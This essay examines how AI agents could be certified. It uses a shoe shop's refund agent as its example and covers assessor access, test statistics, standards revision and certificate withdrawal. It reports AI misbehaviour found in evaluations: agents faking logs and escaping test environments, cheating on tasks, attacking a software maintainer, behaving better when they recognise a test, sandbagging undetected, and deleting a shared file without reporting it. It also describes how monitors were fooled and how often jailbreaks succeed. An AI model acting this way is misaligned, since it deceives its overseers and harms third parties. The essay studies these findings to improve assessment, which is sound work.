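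Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Japan, where investors rarely sued auditors. In 2006 the regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, over its part in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found that about a quarter of the firm's clients then left. Companies evidently valued an auditor that investors would believe, even though the companies themselves chose and paid it.

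Legal liability can add to the loss, but it can also make assessors too cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, exposed rating agencies to more lawsuits. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that the agencies then gave lower corporate bond ratings and more false warnings, with no sign of greater accuracy. A certifier facing similar liability might fail good agents to protect itself. The shoe shop's vendor might then make its agent refuse more refunds, which would hurt honest customers.

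The main weakness of the argument is that a firm's reputation may not restrain the people who make the decision. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was too little to justify risking the whole firm, but the partners who handled Enron's account depended heavily on it. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came to light and prosecutors charged the firm. A certifier can reduce this risk by having someone from another office, with no stake in the client, make the final decision.

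Reputation also works only if people find out about mistakes reasonably soon. The shoe shop can see a wrongful payment in its accounts within weeks and warn other shops about the certifier that passed the agent. It seems reasonable, then, for the vendor to choose and pay the certifier, as long as the shop can read the full report. If an assessor wrongly concludes that a frontier model is under control, the mistake may go unnoticed for years or come to light only through a disaster. The developer should still pay for that assessment, but someone else should choose the assessor.

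## What a certifier needs to see, and what its tests can show

Even when somebody else picks the assessor, the developer usually decides how much the assessor can see, and assessors who see more are often less free to report it. Anyone can chat with a shoe shop's refund agent and publish what happens. An evaluator working in the model developer's office can read training records and question engineers, but only after signing an agreement about what they may disclose.

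The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of inside access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, which no outsider could have obtained. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the engagement (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

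Charnock and colleagues would keep this kind of access but narrow the developer's right to make cuts. A developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. They also consider an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings altogether. The clause might persuade more developers to let evaluators in, but a developer would be most likely to use it when the findings were worst.

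### Four levels of access

A certifier with access only to the public product can have testers pose as customers to find out how often the refund agent pays cheats or turns away honest people, but it can learn little about why. Even the $5,000 daily limit is hard to check this way, because a tester would have to talk the agent into 50 refunds of $100 in one day to reach it.

With access to the agent's configuration and logs, a certifier can check that the payment tool itself enforces the limit. The logs also show how an agent passed a test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the records of 22 models attempting hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, the pass rate was 26.1%. A certifier who saw only the scores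 would have overrated nearly all of the models. Strict warnings reduced the cheating, but eight models still cheated.

Logs can be incomplete or false. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of transcripts the agents had faked the record of their commands. AI monitors that read logs also miss some cheating, so Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates it gets from such a monitor as lower bounds. The certifier can check the refund agent's logs against the payment company's records, which the agent can't edit.

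Training records can reveal problems that tests of the finished model would probably miss. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic found a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Rewards like that could teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would make its logs less useful.

Certifiers with access to the model may also test versions with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some outside evaluators doing this in cybersecurity work. These tests measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed, so the results don't apply directly to the product customers use. Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding to an "evaluation boundary", meaning the exact version, tools, uses and conditions the assessors examined.

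Access to staff and decisions helps a certifier find out whether a company's safeguards work in practice. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR reports that one of its employees and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses.

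Company figures can't replace this kind of investigation. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that its agents escaped from. An evaluator who could ask engineers which tests were exempt might have found that gap before the attack.

Engineers may watch their words around an evaluator, or move a discussion to a channel the evaluator can't read. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to trust their hosts too much. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings, which would restore some distance without giving up the access.

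Few agents justify all this. For the refund agent, configuration and logs are probably enough, because the payment tool caps the losses regardless of how the developer trained the model. If a frontier laboratory's agents can alter the laboratory's monitoring, evaluators need to see everything, including how managers respond to warnings.

### When the vendor doesn't have the records

The shoe shop's vendor can give a certifier its instructions, tool settings and logs, but it rents the model from another company and has probably never seen the training records. Kalkar and colleagues call the model developer's knowledge "upstream information" and knowledge of what happens when people use the system "downstream information". The vendor lacks most of the upstream information. Some downstream information may not exist, because few shops count the customers who give up after a wrongful refusal.

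Michigan's unemployment agency similarly relied on a software supplier, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it credibly, completely and on time, which impeded later audits. A vendor with 30 employees has less influence over a frontier laboratory than a state agency has over its contractor.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to share some documentation with companies that build on them. Kalkar and colleagues would also require developers to share upstream information with the assessors of deployed systems. A company building on a model would then learn how the model performs in its product without receiving the developer's trade secrets. The cheapest approach would probably be to assess each model once and let the certifiers of all the agents built on it reuse the findings.

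Until developers share more, certifiers will often lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result. A certifier that can only pass or fail an agent must choose one when evidence is missing. If it passes the agent, a vendor with damaging logs benefits from losing them. If it fails the agent, it punishes honest vendors for gaps in records that their suppliers keep. A third result avoids both problems, as long as the vendor isn't certified for the requirement that lacks evidence.

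A timid certifier could misuse this result to avoid telling a client that its agent is unsafe. The certifier's report should therefore state what evidence is missing, who holds it and what would settle the question. Buyers could then ask the model's developer for the records, or choose an agent built on a model whose developer provides them.

### What 5,000 clean tests support

Suppose testers put the refund agent through 5,000 conversations and find no wrongful refunds. The agent may still fail occasionally. If it fails in a fraction p of conversations, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is:

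(1 − p)^5000

The chance of a clean result is 5% when the failure rate p is about 0.06%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.06% the 95% upper bound. This bound is equivalent to 600 failures in a million conversations. For any large number of tests with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

The shop's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, or 730,000 a year.

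| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year this would allow at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | About 4,400 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | About 440 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | About 44 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | Fewer than 1 |

The 440 wrongful refunds, at $100 each, would cost the shop $44,000 a year, which it might accept. The same bound would be useless for an agent whose failures each cost $20 million. By this calculation, the 900 or so tests behind KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate could support a bound no lower than about 0.33%.

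Some serious failures are much rarer than 0.06%. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six that were involved in incidents, or about one in 23,500. The incidents included unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. If every run had the same chance of causing an incident, a tester who ran 5,000 would have had about an 81% chance of seeing no incidents.

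The runs probably weren't independent, though, since four of the six affected the same organisation. A certifier can easily make the same mistake with its own tests. If it produces 5,000 conversations by rewording 50 scripts, and every version of a script succeeds or fails together, the conversations count as only 50 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 5.8%, nearly 100 times what it would be for 5,000 independent tests.

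Vendors can also get a clean result by submitting an agent repeatedly. An agent that fails 0.06% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 5,000 tests without a failure. If the vendor submits it ten times, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. The certifier should therefore record every attempt.

### Attackers who keep trying

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the testers send only ordinary requests, a test without failures is little evidence that the agent can resist thieves, who look for its weakest point and repeat whatever works.

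In spring 2025 Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety and security, ran a public contest with UK AISI in which people attacked 22 models acting as agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4%. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and about a 97% chance in 100. According to Towards AI, attackers succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

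Newer models have better defences, but repeated attempts can still get past them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures, among other things, how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

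A certifier should therefore ask how much a successful attacker could take, as well as how often the agent resists attacks. At the shoe shop, the payment tool caps the loss at $5,000 a day, even against new kinds of attack, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays of the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested, according to the institute's October 2026 report on the incident.

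The newer models' results may mean that Anthropic made the models safer, or that the models held back because they suspected a test. These explanations have very different implications for a certifier, and both are probably partly true. Mistaking a real target for a fictional one doesn't seem to fully explain Mythos 5's attacks, because telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce them, though it may not have believed this.

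Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If it passes 5,000 tests, only 1,000 of them provide any information about how it treats real customers. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.06% to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. If the agent recognises every test, the certifier learns nothing about its ordinary behaviour.

It is hard to know what share of tests a model recognises. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A certifier could detect that rise only with access to versions of the model from partway through training. These figures exclude any cases in which the model noticed the test but didn't mention it. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when asked, can deliberately do badly on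 evaluations in ways that monitors built to catch this don't detect.

More realistic tests help, but comparing the tests with real use is a better check. The certifier could pick 5,000 of the shop's real conversations at random and have people examine the refunds. If they found 20 wrongful refunds where the tests had found none, the tests would be a poor guide to real use. The agent might have recognised that it was being tested, or the testers might have misjudged what customers do.

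### When the vendor replaces the model

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

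Cheating rates vary widely across the 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

If the shoe shop's vendor switched from Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money, the agent could keep its name, instructions and tools while running on a model that cheated almost 80 times as often in these tests. The developer's name wouldn't reliably indicate how often a model cheats either, since Google also makes Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The certifier should treat Astra's results as evidence about Astra only.

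This doesn't mean that 62.8% of refund conversations would go wrong, because Gray Swan's scenarios differ from the shop's and the payment tool would block some kinds of cheating whichever model the agent used. The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled refund work, the model could be a bad choice for the shop despite its excellent score.

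A certifier would therefore want the results for each scenario and enough detail to judge how closely the scenarios match the agent's job. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the match harder to judge. The tracker is probably most useful as a warning. A vendor that wants to switch to a model with a much higher rate should have to explain why its agent would still be safe.

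### The shortage of assessors

Running 5,000 test conversations takes little labour, because other AI systems can play the customers. But few people can judge whether the conversations resemble real ones, whether the agent recognised them as tests and whether the logs are complete. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of frontier companies. They also want assessment teams to include people who know the setting, such as someone who has worked handling refunds.

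Assessments from inside a company require many experts. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic. If ten developers each hosted that many all year, they would need 60 specialists, and more if evaluators rotated to stay independent. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from research and from testing models before release. AI can do some of the analysis, but the agents to which METR and Redwood had to delegate much of it in the Hugging Face investigation were often unreliable.

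Stricter independence rules make the shortage of qualified evaluators worse. Waiting periods make the job less attractive, and banning everyone with past ties to a frontier company would rule out many of the people who understand its systems. Charnock and colleagues consider such a ban impractical and rely mainly on evaluators disclosing their conflicts of interest.

The shortage of experts hurts internal certification least, because developers already employ many of them and can pay them well. A consortium can borrow its members' staff, and a commercial certifier can train auditors to apply the same list of requirements to many similar agents. State-approved bodies that assess frontier models have the hardest task, because they need the same experts, have to turn away those with the closest ties to developers and may not be able to match developers' salaries.

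Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, whether or not enough auditors are ready. If there are too few, Kalkar and colleagues offer a state that approves assessors better options than lowering its standards. The state could limit each body to the kinds of work it has shown it can do, and let specialists from several organisations form a team under one accountable leader. It could also slip simulated cases into assessors' ordinary work to check whether they notice the faults. That would take longer than accepting a firm's list of credentials, but would give buyers and officials a much better idea of whose findings to trust.

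## How standards and certificates are revised as agents change

Even a good assessor's findings describe an agent that the vendor may replace within weeks. The agent, its certificate and the standard change at different rates. The agent changes whenever somebody alters its model, instructions, tools or permissions. The tests behind the certificate get older until it expires. The standard falls behind as attackers find new tricks and companies build kinds of agent it wasn't written for. The shoe shop's vendor might edit its agent's instructions every week and renew its certificate every year, under criteria that nobody has revised for five years.

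### Who controls each clock

Under all four arrangements, the vendor decides when to change the agent, but the company that makes the underlying model can also cause changes. It can retire an old version, and a vendor that always requests the latest version may get a new model without doing anything. A certifier can't prevent these changes and can only decide how they affect the certificate.

| Scheme | Who decides when to reassess | Who revises the criteria |
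|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer, which can retest overnight or put it off | The developer, within weeks if it wants |
| Industry consortium | The consortium's certification office, under rules its members set | The members, by vote or consensus |
| Commercial certifier | The certifier, within limits its customers will accept | The certifier, if it owns the standard |
| State-approved body | The law sets a minimum; the body may add to it | Legislators for the law, and the body or a standards organisation for the methods |

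Internal certification is the fastest in every respect, but a developer in a hurry can also extend its own certificate. A consortium can be slow to add a requirement that several members would fail.

State schemes tend to fix an interval in law, such as the year between audits in Illinois. A leading laboratory would release about six models between those audits if it released one every two months, the figure given by Kalkar and colleagues. Legislators can let assessors choose their own methods, as Ohio's bill does, and revoke the approval of any assessor whose methods become obsolete.

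### Five years at ISO

ISO and the IEC revise a standard in much the same way as they write one:

1. The committee's member countries vote on whether to start the project.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft, sometimes more than once.
4. National standards bodies vote on the improved text over 12 weeks. It needs two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.
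5. If the text still needs technical changes, the national bodies vote again on a final draft, usually over eight weeks.

An ISO standards project normally gets 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues, not as unanimity. Members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

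Certificates can lag further behind. In October 2022, ISO and the IEC replaced the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, their information security standard, and certified companies had three years to switch to the new edition. A certificate that was valid in mid-2025 could therefore still be based on criteria from 2013.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023, so its first review could come as late as 2028. Most certifiers work on a three-year cycle, according to Vanta, which sells compliance software. Between full audits, they carry out surveillance audits, which usually cover only key parts of the management system.

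This pace is less of a problem because ISO/IEC 42001 covers procedures. A rule that someone must approve changes to an AI system will probably still make sense in 2030, whereas a list of attacks to try on an agent that handles refunds would be out of date before the second vote.

### The EU's late standards

EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act's requirements in general terms and left the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee drafts them. National bodies comment and vote, and the Commission then checks the text against the law. Companies that follow a standard get its main legal benefit only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Their systems are then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

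In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public enquiry until 30 October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC also agreed to let small groups finish several delayed drafts, and to publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Skipping the vote saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text that the drafters changed after the enquiry.

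Lawmakers postponed the law's main high-risk requirements to December 2027, largely because companies had no standards to follow. If the biometric standards came even later, some makers would also have to use a notified body.

Under the EU AI Act, certificates from notified bodies can last up to four years for biometric and other listed high-risk uses, and up to five years for AI in regulated products. But a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its certificate hasn't expired.

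### AIUC-1's quarterly revisions

AIUC revises its AIUC-1 standard every quarter and can change the text without waiting for a vote. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the updates are meant to follow new AI capabilities, research and real incidents. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the standard requires outside tests at least every three months.

The extension to coding agents shows why a certifier might want to revise a standard this quickly. A chatbot's bad answer goes to a person, who may notice the mistake, while a coding agent's bad output can go straight into a working application. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* describes how AIUC-1 grew to cover this risk. The July 2026 text includes a requirement to promote secure patterns in generated code, such as checking that a software package exists before telling a program to install it. Another requirement covers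 leaked passwords and keys, including those an agent writes into its code. Lovable makes a coding agent and knew the risks better than most, but it helped write the white paper while preparing for its own audit against AIUC-1.

The change log also records removals. In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes into one on assigning responsibility for them. That merger seems harmless. AIUC also merged "Share transparency reports" into a requirement to document a transparency policy. The remaining requirement, as AIUC words it, is to maintain a repository of model descriptions and similar reports. It doesn't mention sharing them, and it's optional. If the old requirement was compulsory, the merger weakened the standard, and a buyer who saw only the word "merged" wouldn't notice.

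Even a standard revised every quarter can fall out of date between revisions. AIUC's July release refers in several places to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting models to tools, and a new version of MCP came out 13 days later, on 28 July. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls it a break with the earlier standard, partly because connections no longer begin by setting up a session. AIUC-1's advice to authenticate whoever connects still applies, but its suggestion to log how long each third-party session lasts may make little sense for the new connections.

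Frequent releases don't prevent all of the lag, because somebody also has to check the old text. The July text suggests that testers draw on a 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, but NIST published a new edition in March 2025, which AIUC itself cites elsewhere in the same submission. Any of five quarterly releases could have included the correction.

| | ISO/IEC | EU harmonised standards | AIUC-1 |
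|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a revision | Committee members | Usually the Commission, by request | AIUC |
| Who approves it | National bodies | National bodies, then the Commission | AIUC |
| Usual pace | Review at least every five years; 18 to 36 months to revise | Similar, plus the Commission's check | Every quarter |
| Life of a certificate | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance | Up to four or five years where a notified body is involved | 12 months, with outside tests at least every three |

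### Two models that nobody outside tests

Suppose the shoe shop's vendor adopts a new underlying model every two months, and outside testers examine whichever version is newest every three months.

| Model adopted in month | Outside test | Months in use without a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Month 3 | 1 |
| 4 | None | 2 |
| 6 | Month 6 | 0 |
| 8 | Month 9 | 1 |
| 10 | None | 2 |

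The models adopted at months 4 and 10 never get an outside test, because the vendor replaces each of them on or before the date of the next test. The models from months 2 and 8 each run for a month before the testers reach them. The shop therefore spends six months of the year on a model that no outsider has tested. At 2,000 conversations a day, that is about 365,000 conversations, all under a valid certificate.

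The vendor's own tests fill part of the gap. AIUC-1 requires a company to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those changes internally before they go live, and it lists a change of model as an example. The vendor would therefore have tested the month 4 model, but the shop would be relying on internal certification, which it had bought a certificate to avoid.

A dishonest vendor could exploit the timetable by running an expensive, careful model in the week of each test and a cheap one the rest of the time. Testing on random dates would make this much riskier, as would comparing the model named in the test report with the one in the shop's logs.

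Full recertification after each change isn't practical. The Cloud Security Alliance says an AIUC-1 assessment takes four to eight weeks, so six model switches a year would require 24 to 48 weeks of assessment. But most of that work concerns policies and controls that a new model doesn't affect. Repeating only the behavioural tests before each switch would take six rounds a year instead of four, and every model would be tested before use.

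### Changes that should trigger a new assessment

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an assessor review its findings whenever a developer deploys an updated model or makes a transformative change to the technology around it. They also propose monitoring incidents and real use between assessments. In more detailed advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved limits or an earlier conclusion. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one where the company can show which parts the change does not affect.

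For the refund agent, a reasonable set of triggers might look like this:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The vendor rewords the returns policy | The vendor tests it; the certifier later checks a sample of the records |
| Model | The vendor switches to a cheaper one | Outside behavioural tests before the switch |
| Tools or permissions | The agent can now change a delivery address, or refund $500 | Outside review of the settings, and attacks aimed at the new power |
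| Use | The shop puts the agent on its phone line, or a pharmacy adopts it | A new assessment of that use; the old certificate doesn't extend to it |
| Scale | Conversations rise from 2,000 to 20,000 a day | A fresh look at the limits, since the same failure rate now does ten times the damage |
| Incident | Thieves trick another agent built on the same model | The same attack within days, and no refunds by the agent if it succeeds |

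The incident row matters even if the vendor has changed nothing. An agent that was safe against every known attack in March can be unsafe in April because someone has published a new one.

AIUC's advice is stricter than its standard, AIUC-1. AIUC advises reassessing an agent after changes to its tools, permissions or transaction limits, among other changes. The standard's examples of changes that need the vendor's approval include a new model, major edits to the instructions and added or removed safeguards, but not new tools or a higher refund limit. As worded, the standard requires outside tests on a fixed schedule, but not after a change.

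Vague triggers for review are easy to dispute. The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to review their audit policies at least once a year "or upon significant changes", so a vendor that wants to avoid the work can claim that few changes are significant. Numerical thresholds are clearer, but they can still miss changes that matter. AIUC-1 gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. If an edit to the instructions cut the share of conversations the shop's agent handled correctly from 96% to 88%, the drop would be just below that threshold but would cause 160 more mistakes a day.

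To detect changes to an agent, a certifier could require the vendor's system to send it a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, tool settings and model name. Even a small edit would change the fingerprint, so the vendor couldn't make one secretly, though the certifier wouldn't learn whether the edit was important. The fingerprint would stay the same if the model's developer altered the model without renaming it, so the vendor's contract with the developer should require notice of such changes.

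While a reassessment is under way, the certificate needs a status between valid and withdrawn. AIUC suggests labels such as "restricted", "suspended" and "due for reassessment". Suspending a certificate because the model has changed needn't imply misconduct, and vendors would be more willing to report changes if customers understood that.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical software. A company that improved an AI tool for reading scans might have needed a new FDA review for each significant improvement. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the company can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

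A plan has three parts. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, the results the new version must achieve and how it will roll out the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. A plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the company to retrain it for a new type of scanner, as long as the new version still catches at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. It couldn't allow the company to make the software look for tumours too, since that would be a new use.

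Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after it goes on sale isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

A plan for the refund agent could let the vendor reword its returns policy every Monday if the new version stays within set limits on wrongful payments and wrongful refusals in 1,000 standard conversations. The plan would not allow new tools or any increase in the $100 limit. This seems a good fit because the vendor makes many small changes of a predictable kind, and an outsider can't examine each one.

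The tests should compare each version with the one the certifier approved, rather than with the previous week's. If the plan let each weekly edit raise the rate of wrongful refunds by 2% over the previous version, 52 passing edits could nearly triple it.

Replacing the underlying model is a harder case. Scan-reading software has a narrow job, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan in the test set. A new general-purpose model may be able to do things the old one couldn't, such as find a route to the payment system that the testers didn't know about. The protocol tests only for failures that its writers anticipated. The vendor also can't describe the changes in advance, because another company makes them.

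I expect a plan to work for a new model only where something outside the model limits the damage, as the payment tool does at the shop. Even then, the outside tests should come before the switch. For an agent that can write to other companies' computers, nobody should approve a model that doesn't exist yet.

The vendor also runs the tests under such a plan, which brings back some of the weaknesses of internal certification. The certifier can reduce these weaknesses by keeping part of the test set secret and rerunning a random sample of the vendor's tests.

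### Speed and stability

Quick revision makes it easier to drop requirements as well as to add them. Vendors complain about requirements that are hard to meet, while the people who benefit from them rarely read change logs. A slow procedure with several votes gives opponents more chances to object to a weaker text, but also to a stronger one. One answer is to let a scheme owner add an urgent test at once, but require it to publish its reasons and wait six months before removing or weakening a requirement.

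Frequent changes are also hardest on small firms. If each quarterly revision took five days of work, a vendor with 30 employees would need 20 days a year to keep up, and one with 3,000 would need about the same. Large companies might even welcome frequent changes. A scheme owner could let existing certificate holders meet most new requirements at their next annual renewal and require immediate action only for flaws that attackers are already using.

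Frequent new editions also make agents harder to compare. With four editions a year and certificates that last 12 months, the agents certified at any one time may have passed four or more versions of the test. Suppose one agent paid out wrongly in 5 of 1,000 conversations under the January edition and another did so in 9 of 1,000 under the July edition. The second agent may be worse, or the July attacks may be more effective. If 200 of the conversations were the same in every edition, buyers could compare the agents on those. The scheme owner would have to keep them secret, or developers would train on them.

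The best compromise is probably to revise a standard's requirements less often than its tests. A requirement that an agent resist instructions hidden in a customer's message could stay the same for years, while testers change the hidden instructions every month. ISO's procedure would suit the requirement, and AIUC's would suit the attacks. Legislators could then refer to the requirement without writing this year's attacks into law.

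### Finding the right interval

Nobody has shown that three months, six months or a year is the right gap between tests. The answer depends on how quickly agents go wrong after passing and what that costs. If a certified agent has a small, constant chance each month of slipping below the standard, and the next test catches the problem, the cheapest interval in months is roughly:

√(2 × cost of a test ÷ (monthly chance of slipping × monthly loss once it has slipped))

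Suppose a round of tests costs $2,000, the agent has a 4% chance of becoming faulty each month, and a faulty agent costs the shop $5,000 a month. The best interval between tests is then about four and a half months. If a faulty agent cost $20,000 a month, the interval would fall to a little over two months, because it shrinks with the square root of the monthly loss. The formula leaves out losses to people outside the sale, which would justify testing more often than the shop would choose.

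Nobody has published how likely agents are to fall out of compliance between tests. AIUC could estimate this from its own quarterly tests by counting how many agents passed one round and failed the next, separating those whose model had changed from those whose model hadn't. If nearly all the failures followed a recorded change, AIUC could rely mainly on tests triggered by changes and run scheduled tests less often. If unchanged agents failed just as often, perhaps because attackers had learned new tricks, scheduled tests would matter more. The yearly checks on payment-card security offer a warning, since Verizon found that most firms had fallen out of compliance between them.

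The scheme owner could also work out how often to revise the standard by keeping old editions and running their tests on agents that later failed in use. If last year's tests caught 18 of 20 faulty agents and the current ones caught 19, quarterly revision would be making more work for vendors while barely improving detection. If last year's tests caught only 8, even yearly revision would be too slow, and ISO's five-year review would be far too slow for any part of the standard that describes an attack.

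## What enforces a certificate

An agent that passed the newest tests can still fail. Suppose thieves discover that the shoe shop's agent accepts forged return receipts, and they use them to take $5,000 a day, the most the payment tool allows. Withdrawing the agent's certificate wouldn't stop the payments. Only the shop or the vendor can switch off the refund tool, and they should do that before anyone writes to the certifier.

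### From complaint to withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, sets out what a certifier should do next. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces many of its rules clause by clause. For the refund agent, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The shop complains to the vendor or the certifier. The vendor must record every complaint about whether the agent meets the certificate's requirements, act on it and show the certifier the records on request.
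2. The certifier checks that the complaint concerns something it certified, then gathers evidence. The vendor has already agreed by contract to cooperate.
3. Someone who didn't work on the original certification decides the complaint, or reviews the decision.
4. If the agent has broken a requirement, the certifier can keep the certificate in force with extra checks, narrow what it covers, suspend it or withdraw it.
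5. After a suspension, the certifier tells the vendor what to fix and restores the certificate once the fix works.
6. The certifier corrects its public records. The vendor must stop using advertising that mentions a suspended or withdrawn certificate.

Narrowing the certificate would suit the shoe shop, since the agent could lose its certification for refunds but keep it for answering questions. The certifier DNV already does something similar with management systems. Its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* makes suspension the normal first step but allows immediate withdrawal in serious cases.

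A customer whom the agent wrongly refused $60 probably doesn't know the certificate exists. Even if the customer complains, the certifier can act only if the criteria cover wrongful refusals. The vendor keeps the complaint records, and under ISO/IEC 17065 each scheme decides whether the certifier must check them. A scheme for agents should require the certifier to read them, because 30 similar complaints from different shops could reveal a flaw that no single shop would notice.

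Public notice is also limited, because the certifier has to treat most of what it learns about the vendor as confidential. Other shops might see that the certificate is suspended without learning why. But publishing the forged-receipt trick immediately would help more thieves than shops. A sensible compromise is to tell every customer at once which function is unsafe and publish the details after the vendor has fixed it.

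These steps will probably not change much soon. The final draft of a new edition of ISO/IEC 17065, described in DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), updates definitions and the treatment of risk but still covers suspension, withdrawal and complaints.

### Who would start the process

| Arrangement | Who can open an investigation | Who can suspend | Who has a reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | An employee who reads the complaint | A senior manager | The manager, who would lose sales; the employee, who may fear for their job |
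| Industry consortium | Its certification office, after a complaint from a customer or member | The same office, under the members' rules | Members whose agents have the same flaw |
| Commercial certifier | The certifier, perhaps after a warning from an auditor or insurer | The certifier | The certifier, which could lose a client and would admit that its tests missed something |
| State-approved body | The body, or the authority that approved it | The body, if the law lets it certify | The body, which may fear for its own approval; officials who approved it |

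A consortium might also be too quick to suspend a vendor, because the vendor's rivals would gain and could push for suspension over a trivial fault. A right to appeal against suspension to people outside the industry would help.

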